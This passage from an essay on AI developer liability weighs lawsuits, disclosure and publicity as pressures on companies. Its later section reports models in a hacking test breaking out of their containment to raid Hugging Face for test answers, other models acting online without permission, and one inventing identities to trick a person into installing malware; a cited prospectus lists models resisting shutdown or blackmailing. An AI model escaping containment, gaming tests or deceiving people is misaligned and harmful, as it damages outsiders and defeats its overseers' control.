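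Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these pressures contributed to the change. Fear of paying damages to one family is unlikely to explain it alone, since OpenAI could easily afford them. A lawsuit can put pressure on a company, whatever its assets, by forcing it to hand over records that journalists and regulators then use. OpenAI also risked losing customers if it did nothing, because the victims in these cases were users or their families. That commercial pressure would be weaker after harm to strangers.

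OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill that would shield developers from some claims over mass deaths suggests that it cares at least somewhat about liability. It does not show that greater liability would make the company safer, because a company with more to lose can spend money on precautions, lobbying or both. Bank shareholders in the 1930s, for example, campaigned successfully to end double liability.

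Liability may most clearly affect what developers tell investors. Securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose its main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risks, including that models may resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Long lists of risks are normal in prospectuses. Disclosing risks protects the company from shareholder lawsuits without making its models safer, although it gives regulators and the public information they might not otherwise have.

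Developers have also taken precautions that no court ordered. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts were voluntary, though a few governments had begun to require some of them. A published plan might help a developer defend itself against a negligence claim, so liability may have been one reason for the plans, but publicity and the prospect of regulation explain them equally well.

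### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days inside its systems. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that was meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test.

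Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so it was legally a stranger. It asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million of computing power to help defend others against similar attacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither when Allen wrote about the incident later that summer. OpenAI has recently been losing more than $100 million a day.

OpenAI had the assets to pay many times over, but no court had ordered it to, and the direct damage appears to have been small because the models touched no customer data. A retention rule would not have given Hugging Face any more leverage. Stricter liability might have, and so might Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses. Weil notes that the failures in this case, weakened safeguards and broken containment, are the ones that would lead to the gravest disasters.

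Other developers had similar incidents. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside company during a test. The UK's AI Security Institute then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 test runs. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update with hidden malware.

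The most visible responses came from politicians and the companies' own leaders. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down, and later that month the heads of several developers signed the White House Accord. Senators called for new liability laws that autumn. None of these steps followed a court judgment or a large payment to a victim, so they are better evidence of the power of publicity and political pressure than of liability. Fear of future lawsuits was at most one motive among several.

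Insurers' behaviour is harder to link to the breakouts. The company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Investors seem to have been largely untroubled. Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 but found enough demand to charge $83, and the price rose by more than a third when trading opened. By then a group of advocacy organisations had also sued it and other developers, alleging that they had knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Investors may have concluded that the test incidents did little damage. But a developer could not have learned from its share price that its containment was weak.
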